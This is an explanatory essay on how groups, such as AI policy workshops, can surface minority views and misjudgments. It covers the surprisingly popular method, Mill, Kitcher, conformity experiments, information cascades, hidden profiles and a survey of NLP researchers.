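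These results don't measure how often minorities are right. Every state-capital question named the state's largest city, which is the kind of question that many people get wrong in the same way. Prelec and colleagues selected the trivia questions so that the majority in a pilot study was wrong on about half of them. On a normal list of questions, the majority would probably be wrong less often, so the method would have fewer errors to correct.

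Weighting votes by confidence is a more familiar remedy, but it did not help with the Philadelphia question, because those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no. Prelec and colleagues also proved that votes and confidence cannot always identify the correct answer, by constructing two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers. On the 290 questions for which they measured confidence, the surprisingly popular method made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting.

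The predictions needn't be precise. Hosseini and colleagues asked 720 online workers to compare countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. In some versions, participants only had to say which answer they expected to be most common, or to put the answers in order. Combining votes with these rough predictions beat the conventional voting rules tested, even when the votes and the predictions were each no better than random guesses. An organiser whose participants dislike guessing percentages could ask one of these easier questions instead.

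### What the method assumes

The proof assumes an unlimited number of honest respondents who reason perfectly about probabilities. They start from the same knowledge, and each receives private evidence that is independent of the others' once the truth is fixed. They also know how the votes would split in each possible world.

Some of these assumptions can fail without doing much damage. If people predict only the vote in the world they think more likely, the method still gives the same answer. If some find the task too hard and write 50%, they push the result towards the majority's answer. Small groups are a bigger problem. In the earlier hypothetical room of thirty, the statement about funding the testing bodies got 26 votes against an average guess of 25, and we can learn almost nothing from a difference of one vote.

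It matters more if people are badly wrong about how common a belief is. Suppose 5% of a town believe a false conspiracy theory that the other 95% have never heard of. The believers predict that 10% of the town will agree with it, and everyone else predicts 1%. The average prediction is about 1.5%, so the theory is surprisingly popular. The proof still holds, because it assumes that people know how many would believe the theory if it were false, and the 95% don't. But a workshop may well include a small group who share a theory that nobody else there has heard of, and the vote would then look much as it does when a few people know about Harrisburg.

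The method also can't make up for evidence that misleads everyone. Prelec and colleagues claim only that it finds the best answer given the available evidence, and they suggest that organisers say so in the question. For example, they would ask whether global temperature is more likely than not to rise by more than some amount "given current evidence", rather than whether it will.

Participants who care about the result may also lie. In the vote on the leaked test, the 28 who disagree could each claim to expect 40% to agree. The average prediction would rise to about 35%, and "disagree" would become the surprisingly popular answer. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system that Prelec published in 2004 and that the newer method grew out of. It rewards people for accurate predictions and scores each answer by the logarithm of its actual share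 divided by its predicted share. With honest predictions, "agree" would score log(30/15), or about 0.69, and "disagree" log(70/85), or about −0.19. Under the model's assumptions, people do best by being honest if they expect the others to be honest too.

*Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) applies the idea to groups of machine-learning classifiers, which normally settle disagreements by majority vote. A classifier doesn't predict how the others will vote, so Luo and Liu trained additional models to predict how much the classifiers would agree. They report better results than majority voting on real data sets. This suggests the rule can be useful even when no one consciously knows something that others don't. However, Luo and Liu had training examples with known answers, which a workshop on the future of AI doesn't have.

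### Statements about AI

The method is easiest to defend for forecasts that will resolve within a few years. Suppose a workshop votes on whether a particular company will release its next model before June. Some participants may have worked with the company and know about a delay. They will also know that the others haven't heard of it, just as people who know about Harrisburg know that others don't. If "no" gets 30% of the votes when the prediction was 15%, the organiser has a good reason to take it seriously, and by June everyone can check. But all 490 test questions had answers that somebody already knew, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts, and they don't show how outlying forecasts about AI have turned out.

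Even here the organiser needs to ask why the predictions were low. In the hypothetical room of thirty, nineteen people doubted the companies' safety pledges, but the average guess was that six would. Under this method, the organiser would conclude that the nineteen were right. That would be reasonable if each of them had seen a company quietly neglect a pledge. But they may all have formed the same general suspicion from the same news stories and kept quiet about it. In that case the guesses were low only because of their silence, and the higher-than-predicted count shows that the suspicion is common without making it more likely to be true.

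Other forecasts may never resolve. If AI causes human extinction, no one will be left to score the forecast, and no one can observe what would have happened if governments had licensed AI models five years earlier. Prelec and colleagues see it as an advantage that their method accepts claims nobody can verify, including conjectures about the effects of a different policy, and their proof does not rely on later verification. A prediction market, in which people trade contracts on future events, can't pay out on such claims.

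The surprisingly popular method requires that more people would believe a claim if it were true than if it were false. That is plausible for the capital of Pennsylvania, because people can learn it from maps, school or a visit to Harrisburg. It is much less clear for extinction by 2100. Researchers who worry about it today are responding to arguments and to the behaviour of current systems, and most of this evidence might look the same whether or not the catastrophe comes. If 30% would agree either way, ideal respondents would predict 30%, and the answer would not be surprisingly popular. If it were surprisingly popular in a real workshop, that would be because participants had misjudged how many others agreed. So for many unresolvable forecasts, a surprisingly popular answer shows only that a view is more common than people supposed. It might show more if participants had specific evidence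 that would be less likely to exist if the claim were false, but no one could check how often the method succeeds on such questions.

Value judgements raise a different problem, because they may have no correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a book chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, describe the existence of an objectively correct alternative as the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems. The proof behind the surprisingly popular method needs it too. Moral philosophers dispute whether a 'should' question, such as whether "governments should take over the leading AI companies", has a correct answer, and a vote won't settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the real problem in politics is often that the question is ambiguous. A treaty may be the "best next step" for preventing a war but not for spreading the benefits of AI, and people who vote on it may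 have different aims in mind. If more participants than expected support public ownership, the organiser has learned something useful about what participants think, but not that public ownership is right.

Still, many judgements about policy depend partly on facts. Schoenebeck and Tao distinguish voters whose preference depends on some unknown fact from those who would vote the same way whatever the fact is. Suppose thirty people vote on licensing AI models. Eight want it regardless, seven oppose it regardless, and fifteen want it only if it would delay dangerous models. If it would, 23 would want licensing, and otherwise 22 would oppose it. The majority's preference therefore depends on whether licensing would delay dangerous models, even though half the group would vote the same way in either case.

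Schoenebeck and Tao designed a voting procedure that uses people's predictions of one another's answers to find the option most would prefer if they knew the relevant fact, while giving them reason to answer honestly. It requires everyone to know how many voters of each type there are, which is a lot to ask of workshop participants. Without that information, an organiser could ask two separate questions. The surprisingly popular method could help determine whether licensing would delay dangerous models, provided that some participants have evidence others lack. An ordinary vote could then record who would want licensing if it worked and who would want it if it didn't.

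## The argument for collecting dissent and the objections to it

A majority vote can't select an answer that nobody has proposed, and neither can the surprisingly popular method. Organisers therefore have to decide whether to go looking for dissenting views before anyone knows which of them are any good. The argument that they should has four premises:

1. Some minority views are true, or contain a reason that the majority has missed.
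2. Ordinary discussion and voting lose some of these views.
3. An organiser can collect them at modest cost.
4. People can examine a view without believing it.

The conclusion is that a group that wants to be right should collect its minority views, but this doesn't quite follow. One good idea in ten thousand would be enough to make premise 1 true, but nobody would read ten thousand statements to find it. The argument also needs some estimate of what the lost views are worth and how much work it would take to find them.

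### Mill on true, false and partly true opinions

The classic defence of unpopular opinions is the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), in which John Stuart Mill gave separate reasons for hearing true, false and partly true opinions.

If a dissenting opinion is true, people who silence it lose the chance to correct a mistake. They can be mistaken even when they feel certain, because every age has been sure of things that later ages found absurd. Mill expected the reply that fallible people still have to act, as governments do when they raise taxes or go to war. He answered that we may act on an opinion that has survived every attempt to refute it, but that we lose this justification if we prevent those attempts.

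Even if a dissenting opinion is false, hearing it helps people understand the true one. People who never hear their belief challenged forget the reasons for it, and eventually much of its meaning. Mill conceded that students can understand geometry without meeting anyone who denies the theorems, because there are no arguments against them. But he thought that in politics and morals, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of refuting the alternatives.

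Mill thought it was more common for each side to have part of the truth than for one side to be entirely right. His example was Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when nearly all educated people admired it. Mill thought the admirers were closer to the truth overall, but that Rousseau had seen what they missed, such as the demoralising effect of an artificial society. Similarly, a workshop participant who wants governments to take over AI companies might be wrong about public ownership but right about a conflict of interest that nobody else has mentioned.

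Most of the chapter is an argument against silencing people, and an organiser who merely fails to ask for dissent isn't silencing anyone. But Mill also thought that in lasting disputes, such as the one between property and equality, whichever side is in the minority deserves active encouragement, because it represents interests that are likely to get less than their share. He thought that social stigma suppressed opinions in England more effectively than the law did, especially among people whose income depended on others' goodwill. A researcher who hopes to be hired by a company represented at the workshop is in a similar position.

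These arguments don't establish how many minority views are worth hearing. Mill asserted that dissenters probably always have something worthwhile to say, but he didn't measure how often they do. His reason for hearing false opinions also depends on people arguing about them, and a participant who just reads a statement in Polis and clicks "disagree" hasn't learned why it is false.

### Why some people should work on the less likely idea

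In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees X-rays are more promising, so they all use them. If that method can't reveal the structure, the community will never find it, even though each chemist made a reasonable choice.

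One of Kitcher's formulas for the chance that a method succeeds when n people use it is:

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly adding people raises the chance of success. For simplicity, he assumes that at most one of the methods will work. Suppose there are twenty chemists, k is 0.2, and p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models.

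| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that the community succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
| 19 | 1 | 64.1% |
| 15 | 5 | 76.0% |
| 12 | 8 | 78.5% |
| 0 | 20 | 29.5% |

The best division of the twenty people puts eight on building models, which everyone considers half as promising as using X-rays. The twentieth person to use X-rays raises the chance of success by only about 0.2 percentage points, because the other nineteen have already done nearly all that X-rays can do. If that person builds models instead, the chance that model building succeeds rises from zero to 5.4%.

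This doesn't justify working on every unlikely idea. With the same figures, a group of four should all use X-rays, and only a fifth person would do more good by building models. Even in the group of twenty, nobody should build models if p for that method is below about 1.3%.

Kitcher also shows that selfish chemists may do better than high-minded ones. If they only want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, some will move to the less crowded method to improve their odds. In his example they end up with fifteen using one method and five the other, which gives the community a 76.0% chance of success, compared with 58.9% if they all choose the more promising method.

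Kitcher's example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no available force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists went on developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for this, even if du Toit was being irrational. This judgment doesn't depend on du Toit having turned out to be right, since Kitcher says much the same of Joseph Priestley, who was wrong. Priestley went on defending phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release, after nearly all chemists had abandoned it.

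These cases also suggest that people can examine a view without believing it. A chemist can build models while thinking that X-rays are more likely to work. Kitcher points out that this makes little sense if she only wants true beliefs for herself, since a theory that is probably false will probably lead her to more falsehoods. It makes sense if she wants the community to find the answer and knows that others are pursuing the likelier theory.

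### Whether diversity beats ability

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page made the stronger claim that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen team of problem solvers will beat a team of the best individuals. In their simulation, each solver searched a ring of numbers for the highest one. A solver had a few fixed step sizes and moved whenever one of those steps led to a higher number. When a solver got stuck, a teammate with different step sizes carried on from the same place. The best individual solvers tended to be alike, so they got stuck in the same places, while a random team usually included someone who could move on.

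Suppose, for example, that a safety plan has ten flaws. Ann finds flaws 1 to 6, Ben finds 1 to 5, and Carla finds 7 to 9. Ann and Ben are the two best reviewers, but together they find six flaws, while Ann and Carla find nine.

Hong and Page also published a theorem to the same effect, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked in 2014 as a misuse of mathematics. She argued that the theorem adds almost nothing to its assumptions, one of which is that wherever a solver gets stuck, somebody in the population can find an improvement. A large enough random team will include everyone it needs, so it will always reach the best answer. The team of top performers, chosen from an enormous population, will consist of copies of the same solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. Thompson also thought that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than of diversity.

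The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation's results, and that random selection was only how Hong and Page got a diverse team. A defender can also accept that the theorem follows easily from its assumptions, because that doesn't make it false. Its relevance to a workshop then depends on whether the workshop meets those assumptions.

In a survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Kevin Zollman concludes that a variety of approaches helps groups with difficult problems but does little for easy ones, which people can solve on their own. The problem solvers in Hong and Page's model could also recognise a higher number as soon as one of them found it. Workshop participants can similarly check a flaw that someone points out, but they can't check which of two AI policies will have better results in ten years. Hong and Page's result therefore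 gives more support to collecting overlooked flaws and reasons than to collecting unusual forecasts.

### How a group can abandon a good idea

A poll report can leave out minority views. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes how a group can lose a good idea even when its members reason well and share everything they find.

Four medical researchers know how well an old treatment works but are unsure whether a new one is better. They estimate the probability that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which happens 16% of the time in this example.

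After the four researchers share these results, their probabilities fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four now use the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment from further work on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at 56% and run another trial.

Zollman then simulated small groups of such researchers, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups found the better treatment more often when each researcher saw only two neighbours' results than when everyone saw all the results, but they took longer.

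Zollman's simulations do not justify asking workshop participants to talk less. He gave the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with higher success rates for the new treatment. At 51%, the advantage of limited communication in a group of six fell to about two percentage points, and at 53% it effectively disappeared. They concluded that reducing communication is poor general advice, partly because a real community seldom knows how hard its problem is.

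They did accept the more general finding that a group benefits if its members keep trying different options for a while. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* similarly argues that many known ways to improve a team's solutions work by keeping those solutions varied until the team agrees.

The diversity of views also has to end eventually. Zollman found in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009) that a group can maintain diversity either by limiting information or by starting with extreme beliefs, but that a group that does both never settles on an answer. Wu and O'Connor warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2023) that methods for preserving diversity can do harm when they delay agreement on a successful theory.

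These models show that premise 2 could be true of perfectly rational groups, but they don't show how often a workshop loses a good view. The simulated researchers also never keep quiet out of politeness, so real groups may lose views in ways that the models leave out. Unlike restricting communication, writing down outlier opinions lets participants talk freely and still have a list of what they might otherwise drop. But a list would have helped the new treatment only if it had led somebody to run another trial.

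### What it costs

Asking for dissent takes little effort. *Contrarianism*, an index of posts on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, includes a thread called "What are your contrarian views?", and starting such a thread takes a few minutes.

Collecting dissent can take little of a workshop's time. If thirty people attend fourteen hours of sessions, the workshop takes 420 person-hours. If each person spends five minutes writing statements and ten minutes voting, the exercise takes 7.5 person-hours, or less than 2% of the total.

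It is reasonable to accept that organisers can collect minority views in little time, but giving all of them a proper hearing takes far longer. If the group collects forty statements and five people discuss each one for twenty minutes, that takes about 67 person-hours, or 16% of the workshop. Contributors also risk colleagues recognising their phrasing and thinking less of them.

A group can record a dissenting view, work on it by looking for evidence and drawing out its consequences, or adopt it and act on it. These differ so much in effort and risk that it helps to consider them separately. Many objections to collecting dissent are really objections to working on it or adopting it.

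### Recording a view

False balance is the objection that applies most directly to recording dissent. Suppose a workshop splits 2 to 28 on whether governments should take over the leading AI companies, and the report gives each side one line. Readers may think the room was evenly divided.

Publishing the counts mostly solves this, but someone can still quote the minority view without the counts. A lobbyist can cite a single recorded dissenter to claim that "experts disagree". An organiser who expects this can keep the list for the participants' own use, but then officials who might have learned from it won't see it.

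Some dissent is insincere or serves a commercial interest. In 2015, the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued that dissent about climate science had obstructed research, because scientists had to keep answering unfounded objections and some became afraid to state their conclusions as firmly as the evidence justified. They proposed that dissent is harmful when wrongly rejecting the accepted view would have severe consequences, the dissenting research violates established standards, and that research protects producers from needless regulation by exposing other people to the hazard.

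Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that tests of this kind can reliably identify harmful dissent. Experts often disagree about which standards apply and how much risk is acceptable, so people using the tests may condemn honest critics. Attempts to discourage harmful dissent may also deter people with good objections.

Anonymity protects a nervous researcher, but it can also hide a participant's interest in the outcome. An employee of an AI company, for example, could submit five differently worded statements that regulation is premature. The organiser can merge statements that make the same point without guessing at anyone's motives. This would prevent one person from making a view look more varied than it is, and the votes would still show how many people accept it.

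### Working on a view

Biddle and Leuschner's complaint about wasted effort is stronger here. Recording an objection for the tenth time takes a minute, but answering it properly could take an afternoon. A group can reasonably refuse to reopen a question it has already examined unless someone brings a new argument or new evidence. This rule would sometimes exclude a correct view that the group had examined badly, but without a rule like it, a persistent participant could take up the whole workshop.

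Kitcher's example suggests how to choose among the rest. A view deserves someone's time if it has a reasonable chance of being right, few people are already working on it, and a small amount of work would make a difference. It doesn't have to be more likely to be right than the majority's view. But the burden falls on the person who does the work, while everyone shares the benefit. Zollman notes that individuals left to themselves may therefore explore too little, so an organiser or funder may have to pay someone to do the work.

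People may also do poor work on a view they don't believe. Mill insisted that we hear arguments from people who believe them, because opponents rarely present them in their strongest form. This weakens premise 4 as a claim about individuals and is one reason to be cautious about appointing a devil's advocate. It matters less for a group, where some members can argue for a view they believe while others examine it.

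Mill admitted that such arguments often make partisans more hostile to each other, but he thought calmer bystanders benefited from them. At a workshop, these would be the participants who haven't taken a side.

### Adopting a view

The most common objection is that most contrarian views are false. Suppose that of the forty statements a workshop collects, only two are both unpopular and right, and the rest are wrong. A group that adopted all forty would mostly be wrong. The objection is decisive against adopting views because they are unpopular, but it hardly counts against spending 7.5 person-hours to record them.

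Even views that pass an examination may be more likely false than true. Suppose a group collects 40 views, of which 2 are right, and its examination approves 80% of the right views and 10% of the wrong ones. On average it will approve 1.6 right views and 3.8 wrong ones, so about 70% of the approved views will be wrong. That rate may be good enough to justify more work on the approved views, but not to base a law on one of them.

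Epistemic modesty means giving weight to the fact that other informed people disagree with you. The philosopher David Christensen illustrates it with two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident. If that is right, a workshop participant whose 29 equally well-informed colleagues all reject her view should probably give it up, unless the 29 are just repeating one another.

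Philosophers disagree about how far a workshop participant should defer when colleagues who seem to be her equals disagree with her. Some hold that she may keep her conclusion if she reasoned correctly. She may also know something her colleagues don't, in which case they aren't her equals on that question. But even if she should defer completely in what she believes and does, the others still need to know what she concluded from her own evidence.

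If people defer before they speak, their votes are no longer independent, so modesty works only if they state their own conclusions first. An organiser could ask participants both what their own evidence suggests and what they believe once they take everyone else's opinion into account.

Modesty is also compatible with working on an unpopular view, as with the chemist who builds models but expects X-rays to succeed. Similarly, a group with a deadline can recommend the policy most members think best and still ask two members to keep looking for evidence that it is wrong.

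## Why people withhold their views or misjudge the room

A group can only examine a dissenting view if somebody voices it. In the hypothetical room of thirty, nineteen people doubted that AI companies would keep their safety pledges, but the subject rarely came up. Psychologists and economists have described four ways a group can fail to hear its members' views or the reasons for them. People who conform give answers they don't believe. In an information cascade, everyone says what they think, but most of the evidence they started with never reaches the others. In a hidden profile, people fail to mention facts that only they know. In pluralistic ignorance, people are mistaken about what the others believe.

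An organiser needs to tell these causes apart because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a secret ballot protects people who are afraid to disagree, but it can't bring out a fact that nobody has thought to mention.

### Agreeing with a group that is wrong

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which groups of seven to nine college men said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of the men in each group were working for the psychologist Solomon Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The real subject sat near the end of the row and answered after hearing most of them. Across 123 subjects, 36.8% of the answers in those 12 rounds followed the group, while people who do the task without any pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time.

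That figure is a share of all the answers given, not of the people who gave them. About a quarter of the subjects never gave in, and some gave in nearly every time.

Asch interviewed each subject afterwards. Some of those who gave in had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others suspected that the group was mistaken but went along anyway, or took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves that they had to hide. A secret ballot would help people who still think the group is wrong, but not those who have changed their minds. Everyone who gave in underestimated how often they had done so, so an organiser who asks participants at the end whether they felt free to disagree will probably get too favourable an answer.

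A small group can exert this pressure. Subjects made mistakes 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents, up to fifteen, made little further difference. If workshops are similar, three people who agree early in a session could be enough to silence someone who disagrees.

When one other person in the row gave correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many mistakes. Asch then tried a dissenter who was even more wrong than the majority, and subjects' errors still fell to 9%. Any disagreement seems to have made it easier for them to report what they saw. This is an argument for letting people voice outlier opinions even if they turn out to be bad, since they may make it easier for somebody else to offer a good one.

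The ally has to keep dissenting, however. In another version of the experiment, he answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and the subjects went back to making about as many mistakes as people who had never had an ally. When he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, their errors rose less.

Other researchers have repeated the basic experiment many times. Franzen and Mader did so in 2021 with 210 students at the University of Bern and reported the results in *The power of social influence*. The students followed the group's wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% if they earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Franzen and Mader also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications, in which the average was 25%.

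Opinions about AI policy are harder to check than the length of a line, so Franzen and Mader's second experiment is more relevant to a workshop. They asked five political questions and assigned subjects at random to hear the rest of the group answer yes or no. When the group said that trade unions should have more power in Switzerland, 72% of subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the group said they shouldn't. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points.

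Franzen and Mader find this 38-point gap astonishingly close to their result for the lines, but the two figures measure different things. The 38 points are the difference between people whom the group pushed one way and people whom it pushed the other way. Nobody answered the questions without group pressure, so the effect in each direction may have been only about half as large.

They point out that their subjects were students who didn't know the rest of the group and may rarely have thought about the questions. People at an AI workshop have often thought about the subject for years, which should make them harder to sway. But they may hope to work with or for others in the room, which gives them a reason to keep quiet that the students in Bern didn't have.

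Groups can also influence people who answer anonymously. In an older experiment by Richard Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader describe, 58% of those under group pressure agreed that a society may suspend free speech whenever it feels threatened, compared with 19% of those who answered alone. With only 50 people in one condition and 40 in the other, the figures are rough, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. An anonymous vote held after two days of discussion can protect people from embarrassment, but it may not undo the discussion's effect on their opinions.

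### How a group can copy its first two speakers

A person may also reasonably repeat other people's answers, because those answers are evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people who all reason this way can all reach the wrong answer. In an information cascade, people rationally follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.

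Suppose a chair asks 21 people in turn whether a new method for detecting deception in AI models works. Beforehand, yes and no seemed equally likely. Each person has privately run a small test that gives the right result with probability 0.7, and the tests are independent. They answer yes or no without describing their tests, and they care only about being right.

1. The first speaker has only her own test, so she reports its result.
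2. The second speaker can infer the first result from her answer. If his own test agrees, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out, and he goes by his own.
3. The third speaker can infer both results. If both were yes, she says yes even if her own test said no, because two tests outweigh one.
4. The fourth speaker realises that the third would have said yes whatever her test showed, so her answer tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also says yes, and so does everyone after him.

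If the first two speakers disagree, their results cancel out and the third speaker starts afresh, as if she were the first. The group therefore goes on in pairs until a pair agrees. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The chance that the first pair to agree is wrong is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 15.5%

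If the same 21 people voted in secret, the majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time. A cascade does worse because, on average, only three or four people reveal their test results before the rest start copying. The group of 21 then does about as well as five people voting in secret.

Everyone in this example is acting sensibly and honestly. A late speaker who follows the others is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% if she relied on her own test. Copying is therefore the better choice for her, but it hides her test result from everyone who speaks after her.

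The outcome depends heavily on what people do when the evidence for each answer is equal. In the 1992 model, they toss a coin, so the second speaker sometimes repeats the first speaker's answer even though his own test disagreed. With the same tests, the group then ends up wrong about 24.7% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research since 1992, uses the version in which people follow their own evidence.

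When twenty people in a row have said yes in a cascade, only the first two tests support the answer, though an outsider would think the matter settled. If the next participant says her own test was negative, anyone after her with a negative result faces a tie and can say no. One person who describes her evidence, instead of just giving a verdict, can therefore break a cascade.

The chair also causes part of the problem by asking for a yes or no. According to the 2021 review, people's choices can reveal all their evidence if the options are fine-grained enough. If everyone in the example stated a probability, each answer would depend on the speaker's own test, and later speakers could work out the result of that test. Real participants state probabilities less precisely, but their answers would still reveal more than a yes or no.

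It is less certain that people reason like this. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) paid people to guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each person saw a private draw from the urn and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most rounds where it was rational to follow the others.

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, then tested in an experiment whether people form cascades for the reasons the theory gives. They found little support for this, and the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than the theory did. If people generally stick to their own evidence for longer than the theory predicts, real cascades will start later and the group will lose less.

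This seems to conflict with Asch's result, since his subjects followed the group despite excellent evidence that it was wrong. One possible explanation is that people in the urn experiments had no reason to copy except to be right, whereas Asch's subjects had to contradict a row of people to their faces. If so, embarrassment may be a bigger problem for workshops than rational copying. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and none compared the two causes directly.

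### Facts that only one person knows

Suppose Lena, Omar and Ruth have to choose a firm to test an AI model, and the five facts in this table are equally important.

| | Knows about firm A | Knows about firm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lena | It has never leaked a client's data | It is cheaper and can start sooner |
| Omar | It has tested similar models | It is cheaper and can start sooner |
| Ruth | It takes no money from AI companies | It is cheaper and can start sooner |
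| All three together | Three advantages | Two advantages |

Suppose several people each know a different advantage of firm A and the same two advantages of firm B. Each prefers firm B, but they would choose firm A if they pooled what they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because people can identify the best option only by combining facts that each holds alone.

All three would vote for firm B in a secret ballot, and nobody would be lying or copying. Each of them could predict the result correctly, so the surprisingly popular method wouldn't help either. Asking for outlier opinions would also fail, because nobody has one. Lena doesn't disagree with the others, but she knows something they don't and may not realise that it matters.

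The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of task in 1985. Each student read descriptions of three imaginary candidates for student president, and then groups of four chose one. When everyone in a group had read the same complete descriptions, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the best candidate's good points among the four students but showed his faults to all of them. Together, the students in each of these groups still had all the information, but fewer than a quarter of the groups chose him.

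One reason is that a fact has more chances to come up if more people know it. If n people know a fact and each mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it comes up is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In a workshop of thirty where p is 5%, a fact that everyone knows comes up 79% of the time, compared with 5% for a fact that only one person knows. First impressions make this worse. Lena, Omar and Ruth agree on firm B before they start talking, so they may see no reason to exchange facts.

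In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. They also mentioned far more of the facts that members had in common than of the facts that only one member knew. Groups that brought up a larger share of the facts known to only one member tended to decide better. Meeting online instead of in person made no difference, which suggests that moving a discussion onto software won't solve the problem by itself.

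We can't infer from these studies how often real groups face a hidden profile, because the researchers arranged the facts so that first impressions would mislead. In many real decisions, the facts that one person knows will point the same way as those everybody knows. But people invited to an AI workshop for their different expertise probably know different things. An engineer may know that a proposed test is easy to cheat on, and a lawyer may know that the regulator has no power to require it.

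### Two kinds of mistake about other people

In pluralistic ignorance, members of a majority think they are in the minority, as the nineteen people who doubt the pledges do. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was.

The mistake can reinforce itself. A participant who doubts the AI companies' pledges knows that she is staying quiet out of caution, but assumes the person next to her is quiet because he is content with them. He has doubts too and assumes the same about her, so each one's silence confirms the other's mistake. This can happen even if neither is especially timid, and it can start with a few confident people talking about the pledges on the first morning.

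The false-consensus effect is a different pattern, in which people who hold a view give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. In 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated that 33% would.

Expecting others to share your view can be rational. If you know little about the other people in a room, your own opinion is some evidence of what people like you think. In the proof behind the surprisingly popular method, perfectly rational people who agree with a statement predict more agreement than those who don't.

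The two patterns can occur in the same room. Suppose the nineteen people who doubt the pledges guess on average that seven of the thirty are doubters, while the other eleven guess about four. The doubters' guess is higher, which is a false-consensus effect, but both guesses are far below nineteen, which is pluralistic ignorance. An organiser can tell the two apart only by asking everyone for their own view and a guess about the others' views.

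### What AI researchers thought their colleagues believed

Two surveys have asked AI researchers for both their own views and their estimates of other researchers' views. The surveys are now too old to be much evidence of current opinion, but they still show how well researchers knew one another's views at the time.

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed people who worked on natural language processing (NLP), which means getting computers to handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. They analysed answers from 327 people who had each recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements, and chose one of five bands, such as 20–40%, to estimate what share of such researchers would agree. The table shows four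 of the largest errors and one accurate prediction.

| Statement, in short | Share who agreed | Average prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field should make more use of insights from neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
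| A model trained only on text could, in some sense, understand language | 51% | 49% |

The biggest error in the survey was about scaling. The average respondent thought the field was almost evenly divided, but about five in six respondents rejected the claim about scaling. This is a milder mistake than pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, because respondents didn't think the sceptics were clearly outnumbered. On benchmarks, they knew most of their colleagues were critical and only underestimated how many.

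Part of the pattern could come from how the survey measured predictions. If people have no idea what their colleagues think and choose a band at random, the average prediction will be 50%. That will look accurate when opinion is divided and badly wrong when nearly everyone agrees. This might explain why respondents predicted their colleagues' views so well on whether language models could understand language. They also did well on AGI, where 58% thought that understanding its development and risks should be a significant priority for the field, and the predictions were similarly divided.

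However, guesswork can't fully explain the result on neighbouring sciences, because only 11% of respondents chose the correct band, 80–100%, when random guessing would have put 20% there. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, though the differences between confidence levels were small.

Respondents also misjudged which ideas were popular. When asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 33% chose new ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. This was the most common answer, but only 12% expected it to be. A researcher who held this view in 2022 could easily have offered it as an outlier opinion.

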